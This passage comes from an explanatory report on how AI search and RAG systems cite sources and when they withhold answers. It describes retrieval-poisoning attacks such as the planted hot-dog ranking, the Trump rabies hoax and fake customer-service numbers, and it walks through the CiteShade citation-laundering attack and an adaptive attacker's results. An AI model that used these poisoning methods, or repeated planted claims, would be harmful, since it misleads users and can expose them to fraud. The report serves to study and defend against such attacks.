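The rates in the last row are not directly comparable. Editors had already vetted the curated articles, so reviewers could flag those only for being out of date, whereas they could flag web pages only for being untrustworthy or irrelevant. Of the 110 flags on web pages, 87 were for untrustworthiness. The flags covered about 10% of all web citations, but a typical answer had five or six citations, so more than a third of answers included a flagged one.

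The reviewers' comments support the distinction between miscitation and poor sources. Reviewers left 77 comments on flagged web pages. In 17 they objected to partisan outlets, in 16 to opinion pieces and in 15 to second-hand reports where a primary source existed. They mentioned broken links in only six. A flag records a reviewer's opinion of a source and does not show that the claim was false. The reviewers could also see which version had produced each answer.

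Answers with flagged sources were hard to recognise from the text. They did not differ significantly from other web answers in addressing the question, reading well, staying in scope or avoiding invented material. When reviewers judged each answer as a whole, however, they considered 47% of the flagged answers publishable with minor edits, against 81% of the rest.

Restricting the sources greatly reduced coverage. Of the 179 questions that reviewers saw in both versions, the web version alone answered 82 and the curated version alone answered 8. Based on the rates in the table, the curated version gave about 43 accurate and 5 inaccurate answers per 100 reviews, while the web version gave about 78 and 14. When the curated version did not answer, it usually stated that it lacked the material. Its accuracy on the questions it answered did not differ significantly from the web version's, so most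 of the reduction in errors came from answering fewer questions.

Part of that drawback arises because experts wrote this archive between 2011 and 2013 and the service never updated it. An archive kept up to date would cover more of a current debate, but it would still be open to the GopherCite team's objection to lists of approved sites, that no list covers every topic.

A softer restriction, in which the web version's prompt asked the model to prefer a list of trusted sites, had little effect. In a separate test with and without the list, it raised the share of citations to those sites only from 12% to 21%. General-purpose chatbots have a similar problem with sources. The press-freedom organisation RSF found that they provide content from Russian state outlets under sanctions, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026).

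### What a working citation gate catches

A perfect citation gate would remove every claim that its cited page does not support. At the average rate that Onweller and colleagues measured, that would be 45 of every 100 cited claims in a research report. The gate would also remove the dead links in the Tow Center test, ChatGPT's unsupported figures on Chinese exports, and the quotations that the EBU's journalists found altered or made up. Some of the removed claims would be true, and the system would have to find better sources for them or leave them out.

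Other errors in the EBU study would be much harder to catch with a support checker that assumes the cited text is reliable. Copilot's answer to the BBC described a bird flu vaccine trial as under way in Oxford, but its source was a BBC article from 2006. Perplexity's answer to Radio France included the claim that arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla can provoke hostile reactions, without disclosing that this came from a satirical column. Catching such errors requires checking the source itself, including its date and whether it is satire.

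A cited page can also support a claim without being the page that led the model to it. Even when citations identify the model's actual source, a planted page that states a falsehood plainly can be easier to cite accurately than genuine evidence spread over several pages.

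## The hot-dog hoax and other pages planted for AI search

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain planted a false page on his own website to see whether AI tools would repeat it. Lily Ray, a specialist in improving search rankings, had told him how widespread the practice was. Germain describes the test in the Scientific American interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He wrote an article titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" and ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that never took place. He filled the other places with invented reporters and real ones who had given permission.

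The page took 20 minutes to write, according to eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded* (2026), which quotes Germain's BBC article. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews (the AI-written summaries above Google's search results) were repeating the ranking. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Gemini reproduced the text almost word for word.

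Anthropic's chatbot Claude did not repeat the claim. Gizmodo suggests that Claude was either more discerning or slower to pick up the page. Rejecting the page after reading it would show some defence against other false pages, whereas never having retrieved it may have been luck.

Some of the answers noted that the ranking might be a joke. Germain then added a statement to the page that it was not satire, and for a while the tools seemed to take it more seriously. They probably found the page through live web search, which Ticong (2026) describes in *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*. Training is an unlikely explanation, because developers do not normally retrain a model within a day of a page appearing. The hoax was therefore a small poisoning attack on RAG, although the security expert Bruce Schneier quoted this part of the story under the title *Poisoning AI Training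 Data*.

### A question with only one answer online

A data void is a question on which almost nothing relevant exists online. Gizmodo found that Google had recorded almost no search interest in hot-dog-eating tech journalists, so nobody had much reason to write about them. Germain's page was the best match for the question because it was almost the only one.

An attacker's text normally has to compete with accurate text, and this competition sharply reduced PoisonedRAG's success in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. A data void contains no accurate text to compete with. For example, few people would publish an article saying that tech journalists did not hold a hot-dog contest.

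Like the Tim Cook answer, an answer that linked to Germain's page would have passed a citation gate, because the page explicitly states the ranking. The citation would also be faithful, since the model could only have got the ranking from that page.

Readers can only infer what a confidence gate would have done, because these products do not normally show them a score. The model had no stored information about a real champion to compare with the page, and the search found no other page that contradicted it. Repeated samples could therefore all have named Germain.

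The subject was absurd enough that some answers mentioned it might be a joke. A confidence threshold might have withheld the ranking if this doubt had produced a low score. But Germain apparently weakened the doubt by editing the page, so the score would have depended partly on text that the hoaxer controlled.

A careful reader could also treat the lack of other sources as evidence. Suppose 90% of real contests leave at least one independent trace online, such as a local news report, and invented contests leave none. Finding no trace is then ten times as likely if the contest is invented as if it is real (100% against 10%). A reader who started at even odds would now put the chance that the contest is real at 1 in 11, or about 9%.

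The four common confidence scores do not make this calculation. A system that did would sometimes refuse good answers, such as a village museum's opening hours when only the museum's website lists them.

### After the hoax became news

Germain's BBC article and the coverage that followed gave AI tools other pages to find. On 23 February, eDiscovery Today published a retest in which ChatGPT replied that there was no known ranking and offered joking "scouting reports" on five journalists. Gemini still referred to Germain's page but described it as satire designed to test AI search.

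When Gizmodo tried, Google's AI Overview returned an answer that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. After further prompting, it mentioned a "misinformation case" but did not name Germain or link to his page or his BBC article. ChatGPT, when pressed for real information, linked to his page and to follow-up coverage, and attributed the claims mainly to "a single misleading or humorous source." A reader on the first day would have needed to know that the whole ranking rested on that one page.

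A strict citation requirement could have blocked Google's corrected answer, because a system may find no page stating that such journalists do not exist. GopherCite had the same problem with the question about Red Bull. The original false ranking, however, had a page that fully supported it.

These retests do not show that the companies had fixed the underlying weakness. Germain had planted a second page, about traffic police who excel at hula-hooping. When a Scientific American host searched Google for the subject while interviewing him, the AI Overview drew on Germain's website and described two of the invented officers. The hot-dog answers may have improved only because other pages now explained that hoax, or because the companies had corrected that particular answer.

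Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take Germain's title with a page claiming she had won a later contest. Her attempt failed, but the AI tool still named Germain as champion, so it had not become more sceptical. Germain told Scientific American that his claim probably had more weight in search because his BBC article and several blog posts had repeated it, even though the BBC article said it was untrue. If he is right, debunking a hoax can strengthen it in a system that gives weight to repetition regardless of what the pages conclude.

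A reader commenting on Schneier's post *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) pasted an answer from the chatbot Grok. The answer called Germain the "current reigning (and self-proclaimed) champion" and then explained that he had made the contest up.

Corrections have had mixed results elsewhere too. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims before and after it published articles debunking them. Grok and one Gemini model used its fact checks to correctly identify some images of Earth as AI-generated, but two other Gemini models still gave incorrect information.

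Chatbots did better in the NPR and NewsGuard test of state-backed falsehoods. The 30 questions concerned narratives that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026 (NPR, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). One narrative falsely blamed Ukraine for damage to a historic monastery that Russia had shelled. Accurate reporting on such events is usually easy to find, so the good results do not show how the same chatbots would handle a data void.

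### A false report of the president's death

In June 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo showed users an answer stating that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June. The answer was generated by Search Assist, a feature that writes short replies from web pages. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), the answer cited a false article on a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report.

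The story began on r/poisonai, a Reddit forum whose members invent falsehoods for AI systems to pick up. They claimed that Vice President JD Vance had caught rabies and bitten Trump. Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) recounts that a fake news site, apparently written largely by AI, then ran an article based on the forum's posts. The article made the story appear independently confirmed, although both versions came from the same pranksters. Any defence that requires several sources to agree has to count such copies as one source.

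Search Assist already had a citation requirement. DuckDuckGo says in its help pages that the feature's answers "always link directly to one or two sources." A tool that checks whether sources support a claim should have removed the link to the unrelated ABC News report. It would have kept the WKNA49 link, so the false claim would still have reached the reader with a valid citation.

A narrow question can create a data void even about a subject as widely covered as Trump. Reporters had no reason to mention rabies in ordinary news about him, so a search combining his name with the disease could easily return the hoax first. A model whose training ended before June could not rule out a recent death from memory. Reports of Trump's activities after 7 June would have contradicted the story, but the system needed to search for those too. A confidence score based only on pages about Trump and rabies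 might not reflect the contradiction.

Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, blames the error partly on the coordinated hoax and partly on the AI, which combined its sources badly and invented connections between them. He adds that DuckDuckGo relies on other companies' models, including small ones such as GPT-5.4 nano, and that AI tools cite Reddit particularly often. A stronger model might have detected that the ABC News report did not fit. It might also have flagged the claim that a vice president had bitten the president as implausible, but that check would not have caught a hoax with a more believable cause of death.

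### Self-promotion and fake support lines

Businesses have more to gain from planted pages than pranksters do. In examples that Germain found and Gizmodo repeats, AI tools falsely described a brand of cannabis gummies as free from side effects. Searches for the best hair-transplant clinics in Turkey and the best companies for gold-based retirement accounts produced answers taken from the companies' own press releases.

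Germain also told Scientific American about a study of searches for the best product or service in a category. In about 44% of cases, he said, ChatGPT cited a blog post in which a company ranked itself above its competitors. These searches return plenty of pages, but many come from companies with something to sell. A confidence gate might work better here than in the hot-dog case because rival companies each rank themselves first, so their pages disagree. For that to happen, the system would have to retrieve several of these lists, and its confidence score would have to fall when they conflict.

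Fake customer-service numbers can do more direct harm. Scammers publish their own phone numbers as those of well-known companies. The security company Aurascape found that Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews had given out such numbers, according to Gizmodo. Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* describes one AI summary that gave Apple Pay users a false support number, where scammers asked for sensitive account information. Graphika links the scam to a wider campaign against users of payment services, including Venmo and Cash App.

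The "Dark Sourcery" campaign of September 2026 also involved fake support numbers. That month, Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reported that ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search were directing consumers to fake call centres for airlines, travel platforms and banks. A screenshot with the article shows an imitation Lufthansa call centre. These reports show that several products have given out fraudulent contact details, but not how often.

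This differs from a data void because a large airline publishes its real number on its own website. A support checker cannot determine which number is genuine, because the fake page states its number just as clearly. Checking whether the page belongs to the company would be more useful. A system could withhold any customer-service number that does not appear on the company's own site, but it would then also have to refuse when it could not identify that site.

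Even this rule can fail, because attackers sometimes add pages or hidden text to legitimate websites, as Google warns in its spam policies. A scam number could therefore appear on a company's real website until someone noticed the intrusion.

### What the companies changed

Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. On 15 May 2026, Google reworded its spam policies to make clear that they cover AI answers in its search engine. The change introduced no new rules, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), and Ticong reports that Google described it as a clarification.

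Google's policies now classify "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" as spam. Google detects violations with automated systems and, where necessary, human reviewers. It may lower a site's ranking or remove the site from results. These measures act on the source before the AI system reads it.

Lowering a page's rank is unlikely to help much in a data void, however, because there is little else to rank above it. Google would have to recognise the page as a hoax and remove it. The policies also apply only to Google's search results, so they do not stop another company's chatbot from finding the same page.

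DuckDuckGo said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked." It corrected the rabies answer and planned updates to the feature, according to the AI Incident Database. Correcting one answer after journalists report it protects later readers from that hoax, but not from new hoaxes that use different words and pages.

Legal liability might give companies a stronger reason to prevent such errors. Section 230, a US law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Germain suggested to Scientific American that it may not cover AI answers, because the company itself is addressing the reader. The technology companies in the call-centre cases deny liability, according to the headline in Globes.

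### What readers could tell from the link

A link to Germain's page gave readers a fair chance of spotting the hoax, because anyone who opened it would see a journalist's personal website on which he had named himself the champion. Readers who open a company blog can likewise see that the company has ranked its own product first. Germain said that people using ordinary search can see where a claim comes from and allow for bias, whereas an AI answer presents the claim as if it came from the AI company itself. Ray described this to the BBC as a "one true answer" world, in contrast to the older page of ten links.

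Few people may visit the source. Germain told Scientific American that traffic from Google to other sites had fallen by as much as 70% for certain kinds of searches since AI Overviews launched.

The citations for Trump's death were more misleading at a glance. ABC News is familiar, and WKNA49 sounds like a local American television station, so a reader who saw only the names could reasonably think that a national broadcaster and a local one had both reported the death. A reader who opened the ABC News link would have seen that it did not support the claim, but the WKNA49 link led to an article reporting the death. Full Fact found a similar problem in a chatbot's answer about London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, which cited fake news articles as evidence.

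A reader who gets a fake support number may never look at the source, because the number is all they need to make the call. A link beside the number can make it seem safer to dial.

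## CiteShade: a false answer credited to a trusted source

DuckDuckGo's false report of Trump's death linked to both the hoax article and an unrelated ABC News story. If it had linked only to the ABC story, the citation would have been unfaithful and readers would have had no way to find the page that caused the error. In *CiteShade*, Guo (2026) tested whether an attacker can deliberately make a system repeat the attacker's claim and credit it to a source that readers trust.

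### Why the citation and the answer can come apart

Wallat and colleagues set three conditions for a faithful citation: the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. They illustrate the third condition with a question about the capital of Germany. A model can answer "Berlin" from its training alone. If it does so and then cites a retrieved page that gives the same answer, the citation looks the same to the reader as a faithful one. The model might also cite a page about Berlin's nightlife only because the word "Berlin" appears there.

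They tested for this with Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to cite sources. After the model answered a question from five passages, they copied a few words of its answer into a passage it had not cited for that statement and asked the question again. When the model repeated the statement, it cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the passage came from elsewhere in the collection, 57% if the passage had been retrieved but not cited, and 55% if the passage had been cited for something else.

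The 55% is hard to interpret. In a similar test on a smaller model, Khan and Bhuyan found that passages the model already cited for another sentence appeared among its citations every time, even with no words added. In one of their examples, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. Adding four copied words moved the citation to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, although the article was still available.

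Khan and Bhuyan also point out that an altered passage contains words from the claim, so a model told to answer from the passages may be following instructions when it cites that passage. They did not check by hand how often this explains the result. Their figure of one unfaithful citation in seven is therefore better evidence that citations follow wording than that models answer from memory.

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the mechanism inside a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other and measured how much each change shifted the model towards starting a citation or ending the sentence.

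Many components contributed to the decision, and none could produce a citation alone. An important early signal was whether the same name, here "Uganda", appeared in both the document and the question. The model's internal representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences. Amplifying the relevant components by 20% produced more than 90% of the missing citations and hardly changed the answers.

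This suggests that the model selects its citations partly independently of its answers. But Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model forms its answers, so they could not measure how much the two processes overlap. If citations depend heavily on shared names, the model could easily cite a genuine page about a person in support of a false claim about them.

### What the attack achieved

Guo used 200 questions, half from MultiModalQA and half from HotpotQA, two public datasets whose questions mostly require combining facts from several sources. Each question came with three sources. Two contained genuine evidence for the correct answer, and the attacker controlled the third. The attacker could not alter the question, the model or the other two sources.

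For each question, Guo chose a plausible false answer and picked one of the genuine sources as the trusted source. That source was relevant, supported the correct answer, and was meant to contain nothing supporting the false one. Guo calls it citation laundering when the system gives the false answer and cites the trusted source.

The table shows the main attack on the 100 MultiModalQA questions. Qwen2.5-VL-3B is the reference model, on which Guo ran the most detailed tests.

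| Model | Cites trusted source, no attack | Cites trusted source, attack | False answer, attack | False answer citing trusted source, attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 25% | 25% | 68% | 13% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 1% | 0% | 48% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 33% | 91% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60% | 18% | 80% | 9% |
| Phi-4-mini | 41% | 33% | 88% | 27% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 36% | 69% | 85% | 64% |

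Without an attack, the reference model gave the chosen false answer to 1% of the questions. The attack raised this to 68%, even though the two genuine sources were still available to the model. Most of those false answers did not cite the trusted source. Readers would have seen a false answer credited to the trusted source on 13% of the questions. This figure is based on 13 such answers, so the margin of error runs from about 8% to 21%.

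The reference model cited the trusted source in 25% of answers both with and without the attack. If false answers and citations to the trusted source were unrelated, they would coincide on about 17% of questions (68% × 25%), which is more than the 13% observed. Laundering on this model therefore seems to result mostly from the model's existing citation pattern. Without an attack, it cited the second source in 25% of answers and the first in only 6%, and the trusted source was second in the main tests. On Gemma-4-E4B, by contrast, the attack nearly doubled citations to the trusted source.

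Guo concludes that a model's vulnerability depends on how readily it cites, not on its size. A model that almost never cites, such as Qwen2-VL-2B, cannot launder a citation. Among the other five models, the relationship is weak. Qwen3-8B cited the trusted source in 60% of its normal answers but had a laundering rate of only 9%, while Gemma-4-E4B cited it in 36% and had a laundering rate of 64%.

### Removing one source at a time

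To find out which source drove an answer, Guo removed each source in turn and measured how far the model's probabilities for the answer moved. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities:

influence of a source = Σ p × ln(p ÷ q)

Here p is the probability of a possible answer with all the sources present, q is its probability with one source removed, and the sum runs over all possible answers. Guo applies the formula word by word and leaves out the citation markers, so that it measures the removed source's influence on the content.

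Suppose a system has three sources for the question about OpenAI's CEO. Source 1, a company page, and source 2, a newspaper profile, both name Sam Altman. Source 3, the attacker's page, names Tim Cook. The system answers "Tim Cook" and cites the newspaper. The figures below are invented and cover only two possible answers, to keep the arithmetic short.

| Sources supplied | Tim Cook | Sam Altman | Influence of removed source |
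|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All three | 0.90 | 0.10 | |
| Without source 1 (company) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Without source 2 (newspaper, cited) | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Without source 3 (attacker) | 0.02 | 0.98 | 3.20 |

The influence of source 3 is 0.90 × ln(0.90 ÷ 0.02) + 0.10 × ln(0.10 ÷ 0.98), or 3.43 − 0.23 = 3.20. The causal citation gap is the influence of the most influential source minus that of the cited one. Here it is 3.20 − 0.01 = 3.19, so the cited newspaper was not the main influence on the answer.

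If the system had cited the attacker's page instead, the gap would be 3.20 − 3.20 = 0, and the same false answer would pass.

### What drove the 13 laundered answers

Guo writes in the abstract that deletion confirms the attacker's source as "the causal driver in every measured case." The measured cases were 20 false answers from each of the simpler versions of the attack, regardless of what those answers cited. The test did not cover the main attack. Guo measured how much less probable the false answer became without each source, and removing the attacker's source always had the largest effect.

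For the 13 laundered answers from the main attack, Guo measured influence on the whole answer, as in the table above. The attacker's source had the most influence in only 5 of them. In 7, the trusted source that the model cited had the most influence, so those citations were honest by Guo's definition. Guo therefore treats 5%, not 13%, as the main laundering result. The abstract's wording does not apply to the attack that produced its 68% headline figure.

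The other eight false answers probably still came from the attacker's page, because the trusted source was not supposed to contain the false answer and the model almost never gave it without the attack. A cited source can have more influence overall by shaping other parts of the text.

In the OpenAI example, the system might have written "Tim Cook runs OpenAI, a company that dates from December 2015" and taken the date from the newspaper. If removing the newspaper lowers the probability of that date from 0.99 to 0.02, the newspaper's influence rises to about 3.83, above the attacker's 3.20. The gap is then zero, even though the attacker supplied the false name. Guo acknowledges this weakness and suggests measuring influence only on the factual content of the answer.

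### Support checking against causal checking

Guo tested a support checker, which was a separate language model, and a check based on the causal citation gap. The causal check flagged an answer if its gap exceeded a threshold, which Guo set so that no more than about 5% of answers without an attack would be flagged. The table gives results for the reference model.

| | Support checker | Causal check |
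|---|---:|---:|
| Laundered answers caught, main attack | 11 of 13 | 6 of 13 (46%) |
| False alarms | 59% of legitimate citations, no attack | 15% of answers with citations, main attack |
| Extra work per answer | One judgement per citation | Three more runs of the answering model |

The support checker caught more of the laundered answers but rejected 29 of 49 legitimate ones. The reference model cited a source in 49 of 100 answers, so a strict citation gate built on this checker would have displayed only 20 of the 100. Many errors involved sentences such as "this information is from source 2", which make no factual claim for a checker to judge.

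Checkers can have false-alarm rates lower than 59%. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested 14 configurations of commercial models on a mix of genuine and altered legal citations. They wrongly rejected between 4% and 52% of the genuine ones. They caught at least 93% of citations to an unrelated case, but only 37% to 83% of those that gave the wrong page of the right case. On citations from court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 had the fewest false alarms but missed the most wrong pages. Lowering the false-alarm rate can therefore mean missing more sources that are on the right topic but lack the claim.

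Guo argues that support checking cannot solve the problem because it examines only the cited source, and so cannot distinguish laundering from an honest but unhelpful citation. A citation gate should block both, so it does not need to distinguish them. A support checker can catch a laundered answer more easily than an ordinary poisoned answer, whose cited page states the false claim. An attacker facing a good support checker would therefore do better to have the model cite the planted page, which would at least let readers see where the claim came from.

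The causal check missed the seven answers in which the cited source had the most influence, because their gap was zero. When the check flagged an answer, the system removed the most influential source and answered again. This reduced laundering from 13% to 7% of questions, and the system recovered the correct answer in roughly 40% of flagged cases. Accuracy without an attack stayed at 46%.

Guo also tested an attacker who knew about the causal check and adapted to it. Laundering rose to 21% without the defence and 12% with it. That 12% is about the same as the original attack's rate against the undefended system.

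The check requires one run for the original answer and one more for each source, so three sources require four runs and ten require eleven. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, built a similar deletion test for systems with ten passages per question, but switched it off for their full evaluation of 7,405 questions because of the extra runs. A faster version of Guo's check sometimes needs one fewer run, but it caught only 5 of the 13 laundered answers.

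In one example that Faizan and Alharthi tested, the citations matched the expected sources, but one cited passage had little influence on the output and seven uncited passages changed it. The count of seven partly reflects their method, which sets its threshold so that about half of the passages count as influential.

The causal check failed on models that cite heavily. Even without an attack, these models often cite a source other than the most influential one, so a large gap between the two is normal. For Qwen3-4B, a threshold that left 95% of normal answers unflagged would have been 101.8, compared with zero for the reference model, and at 101.8 the check detected no attacks. With the threshold at zero, the false alarm rate on such models ranged from 28% to 45%. The check works best on models whose citations are already fairly faithful.

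### Tracing a false answer after an attack

Deletion can also help investigators who already know that an answer is false find the page that caused it. In one well-known case, Google's AI Overviews suggested adding glue to pizza sauce, based on a joke on Reddit. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding such sources among many retrieved texts.

Removing one text at a time works poorly for finding planted texts when several of them agree, because the remaining ones still lead the model to the false answer. Wang and colleagues used PoisonedRAG to plant five texts per question in the collection, and gave a small model 50 retrieved texts for each question. On Natural Questions, this method found only 24% of the planted texts.

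Testing each text on its own found 87% in under two seconds per answer. This approach fails when two texts produce an answer only together, such as when one states that Alice is taller than Bob and the other that Bob is taller than Charlie. In an experiment with two planted texts that depended on each other, it found 36% of them, while TracLLM found 91%.

TracLLM divides the texts into groups and measures how much each group contributes to the answer, both alone and together with other groups. It discards the groups that contribute least, splits the rest in half and repeats until only single texts remain. On Natural Questions, it found 89% of the planted texts and took about 144 seconds per answer on a server with four high-end graphics processors. In a test with three planted texts per question, removing the five texts it identified cut attack success from 50% to 7%, close to the 5% measured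 without an attack.

By default, TracLLM flags five texts, however many were planted. With one planted text per question, it flagged that text 92% of the time, but most of the texts it flagged were genuine. An operator who deleted all five would lose genuine material. *RAGOrigin*, a system described in *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025), instead adjusts the number of texts it flags to the scores in each case.

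Another tool, *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), uses a model's attention weights, which record how heavily it draws on each part of the input as it writes. On HotpotQA it found 95% of the planted texts, against 80% for TracLLM, and took about 10 seconds instead of more than 100. If the original model is closed, an investigator can use an open one instead. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a search that keeps retrieving and removing suspects until none remains among the top results. This can uncover planted texts that the original answer never used. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) narrows the search to the exact words responsible by masking parts of the retrieved text and running the question again.

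All these tools need someone to notice the false answer first, because they identify only what caused an answer.

### Evidence from stronger models

No published work appears to have repeated CiteShade on larger models. The six models Guo tested have roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters, and the reference model answered only about half of the questions correctly even without an attack. A stronger model might detect that two sources contradict the third, or cite more accurately.

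The experiment has other limits. Guo supplied the same three sources each time rather than letting a retriever choose them. In a separate test, a retriever placed the planted page among its top five results 97% of the time, but the collection held only about 500 documents. Guo, the sole author, checked 22 laundered answers by hand, without independent raters.

The closest evidence from a stronger model comes from the TracLLM experiments, in which GPT-4o was asked to cite the texts that supported a false answer. GPT-4o is now well behind the leading models but much more capable than those in CiteShade. On Natural Questions, it identified 88% of the planted texts, about as many as the TracLLM method did. When the planted texts were also written to keep the model from citing them, the figure fell to 50%. On MS MARCO, another set of search questions, it fell from 78% to 37%.

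GPT-4o was therefore good at naming the source of a false answer unless the planted text interfered with citation. The test measured whether planted texts went uncited, but did not record whether GPT-4o credited a trusted source instead.

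## Sufficient Context and later tests: confidence when the evidence is incomplete or false

Tools that trace a false answer to its source help only after someone doubts the answer. A confidence gate is supposed to act before then, but it needs a sensible threshold and a score that stays accurate when the retrieved text is incomplete, irrelevant or false.

### Where to set the threshold

Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a scoring rule for tests of language models. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is:

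p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is better than declining when its expected score is greater than zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p − pt > t − pt, and cancelling pt leaves p > t, so the chance of being right must exceed the threshold.

A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to losing 1 point for an error, 0.75 to losing 3 (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake) and 0.9 to losing 9. A developer can use the same formula to choose a confidence threshold. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold should be 0.9.

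Most tests effectively set the confidence threshold at zero. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores better than one that admits doubt. They suggest stating the threshold in the instructions for each question.

Models do not follow such instructions exactly. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's open model Gemma 27B first received no threshold and tended to decline only when its confidence fell below about 39%. That would be the right policy if the penalty for an error were just 0.63 points. When the instructions stated a threshold, the model gave its own confidence too little weight, so one extra percentage point of confidence offset only about two-thirds of a percentage point of threshold. An external gate such as GopherCite's avoids this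 problem because software applies the threshold.

The rule also assumes that p is the real chance of being right. Suppose the threshold is 0.75, so a wrong answer loses 3 points, and a model that has read a poisoned passage reports 95% confidence. If that confidence were accurate, answering would gain 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.80 points on average. If only 10% of such answers are correct, the actual average is 0.10 − 0.90 × 3 = −2.60 points.

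### Labelling whether the text can settle the question

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wanted to know whether RAG systems make errors because the model misuses the retrieved text or because the text is not enough to answer the question. They call the text sufficient if it contains everything needed for a definitive answer, and insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

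Rashtchian and Juan, who co-wrote the paper, illustrate this in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (2025) with a question about the "404" web error. The question's premise is that the code is named after the room that held a database of error messages, and the task is to name the laboratory the room was in. A text that places the room at CERN is sufficient, while one that only explains what a 404 error means is relevant but insufficient.

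The story about the room is a legend, and Robert Cailliau, who worked on the early web at CERN, has called it a myth. The text still counts as sufficient because the formal definition requires only that some answer be plausible given the information in the text. "Plausible" here means of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. Joren and colleagues state that sufficient text can contain an incorrect answer. They need to allow this because a live system has no correct answer to compare with.

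People labelled 115 difficult examples. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, agreed with 93% of their labels. An older entailment model agreed with only 83%, although it also received the correct answers. The researchers then recorded how five models responded to the same questions, of which 63 had sufficient text and 52 did not.

| Model | Sufficient text: wrong | Sufficient text: declined | Insufficient text: wrong | Insufficient text: declined |
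|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14% | 2% | 40% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 5% | 15% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 11% | 37% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 5% | 19% | 73% |
| Gemma 27B | 25% | 3% | 35% | 56% |

When the text was insufficient, the models declined to answer at least half the time but answered 15% to 40% of the questions incorrectly. All five models date from 2024, and the groups of questions are small, so a single question shifts a result by about two percentage points.

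Retrieval also made models decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them. The share fell from 100% to 19% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but only from 34% to 31% for GPT-4o. Some of this fall is desirable, because documents make more questions answerable.

Rashtchian and Juan give a more striking figure for Gemma, whose wrong answers rose from 10% without documents to 66% with insufficient ones. The comparison exaggerates the effect, because the 10% covers all the test questions, while the 66% covers only those for which retrieval had not found enough information, which were probably harder.

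### Combining the label with a self-rating

A gate that declined whenever the text was insufficient would lose many correct answers. On three larger benchmarks, leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient text. Sometimes they had learned the answer in training, and sometimes the text supplied the one missing fact. They also had an even chance of guessing right on yes-or-no questions.

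Joren and colleagues therefore combined the label with the model's confidence rating. For open models, they sampled 20 answers per question and asked the model five times whether each was correct. For commercial models, where that many queries would be expensive, they asked for the two most likely answers and a probability for each. A logistic regression combined the rating and the yes-or-no label into one score, and the system declined to answer if the score was below a threshold.

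The combined score raised selective accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points over the self-rating alone. The largest gain was for Gemma on HotpotQA when it answered few of the questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained more than 5 points on the same dataset when it answered about 70% of them. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, the label added nothing for Gemma, which answered only 18% correctly.

Training a model to decline worked less well. The researchers trained the small open model Mistral 7B on 2,000 examples and replaced the answer with "I don't know" in 400 of them that had insufficient text. On MuSiQue, refusals fell from 12% to 2% and wrong answers rose from 59% to 75%.

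These experiments used ordinary benchmark documents with no planted text. Under the definition, an attacker could cause retrieved text to be labelled either sufficient or insufficient. If every retrieved passage names Tim Cook as OpenAI's CEO, the text is sufficient and the combined score rises. If some passages name Sam Altman instead, the text is insufficient because it contradicts itself, which should lower the score.

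The version that Joren and colleagues built for the gate might miss that contradiction. To save computation, they used a smaller labelling model that reads the text in chunks of 1,600 tokens, and they counted the whole text as sufficient if any chunk was. A planted page in one chunk could therefore make the whole text count as sufficient, even if the next chunk contradicted it.

### Contradictory and irrelevant passages

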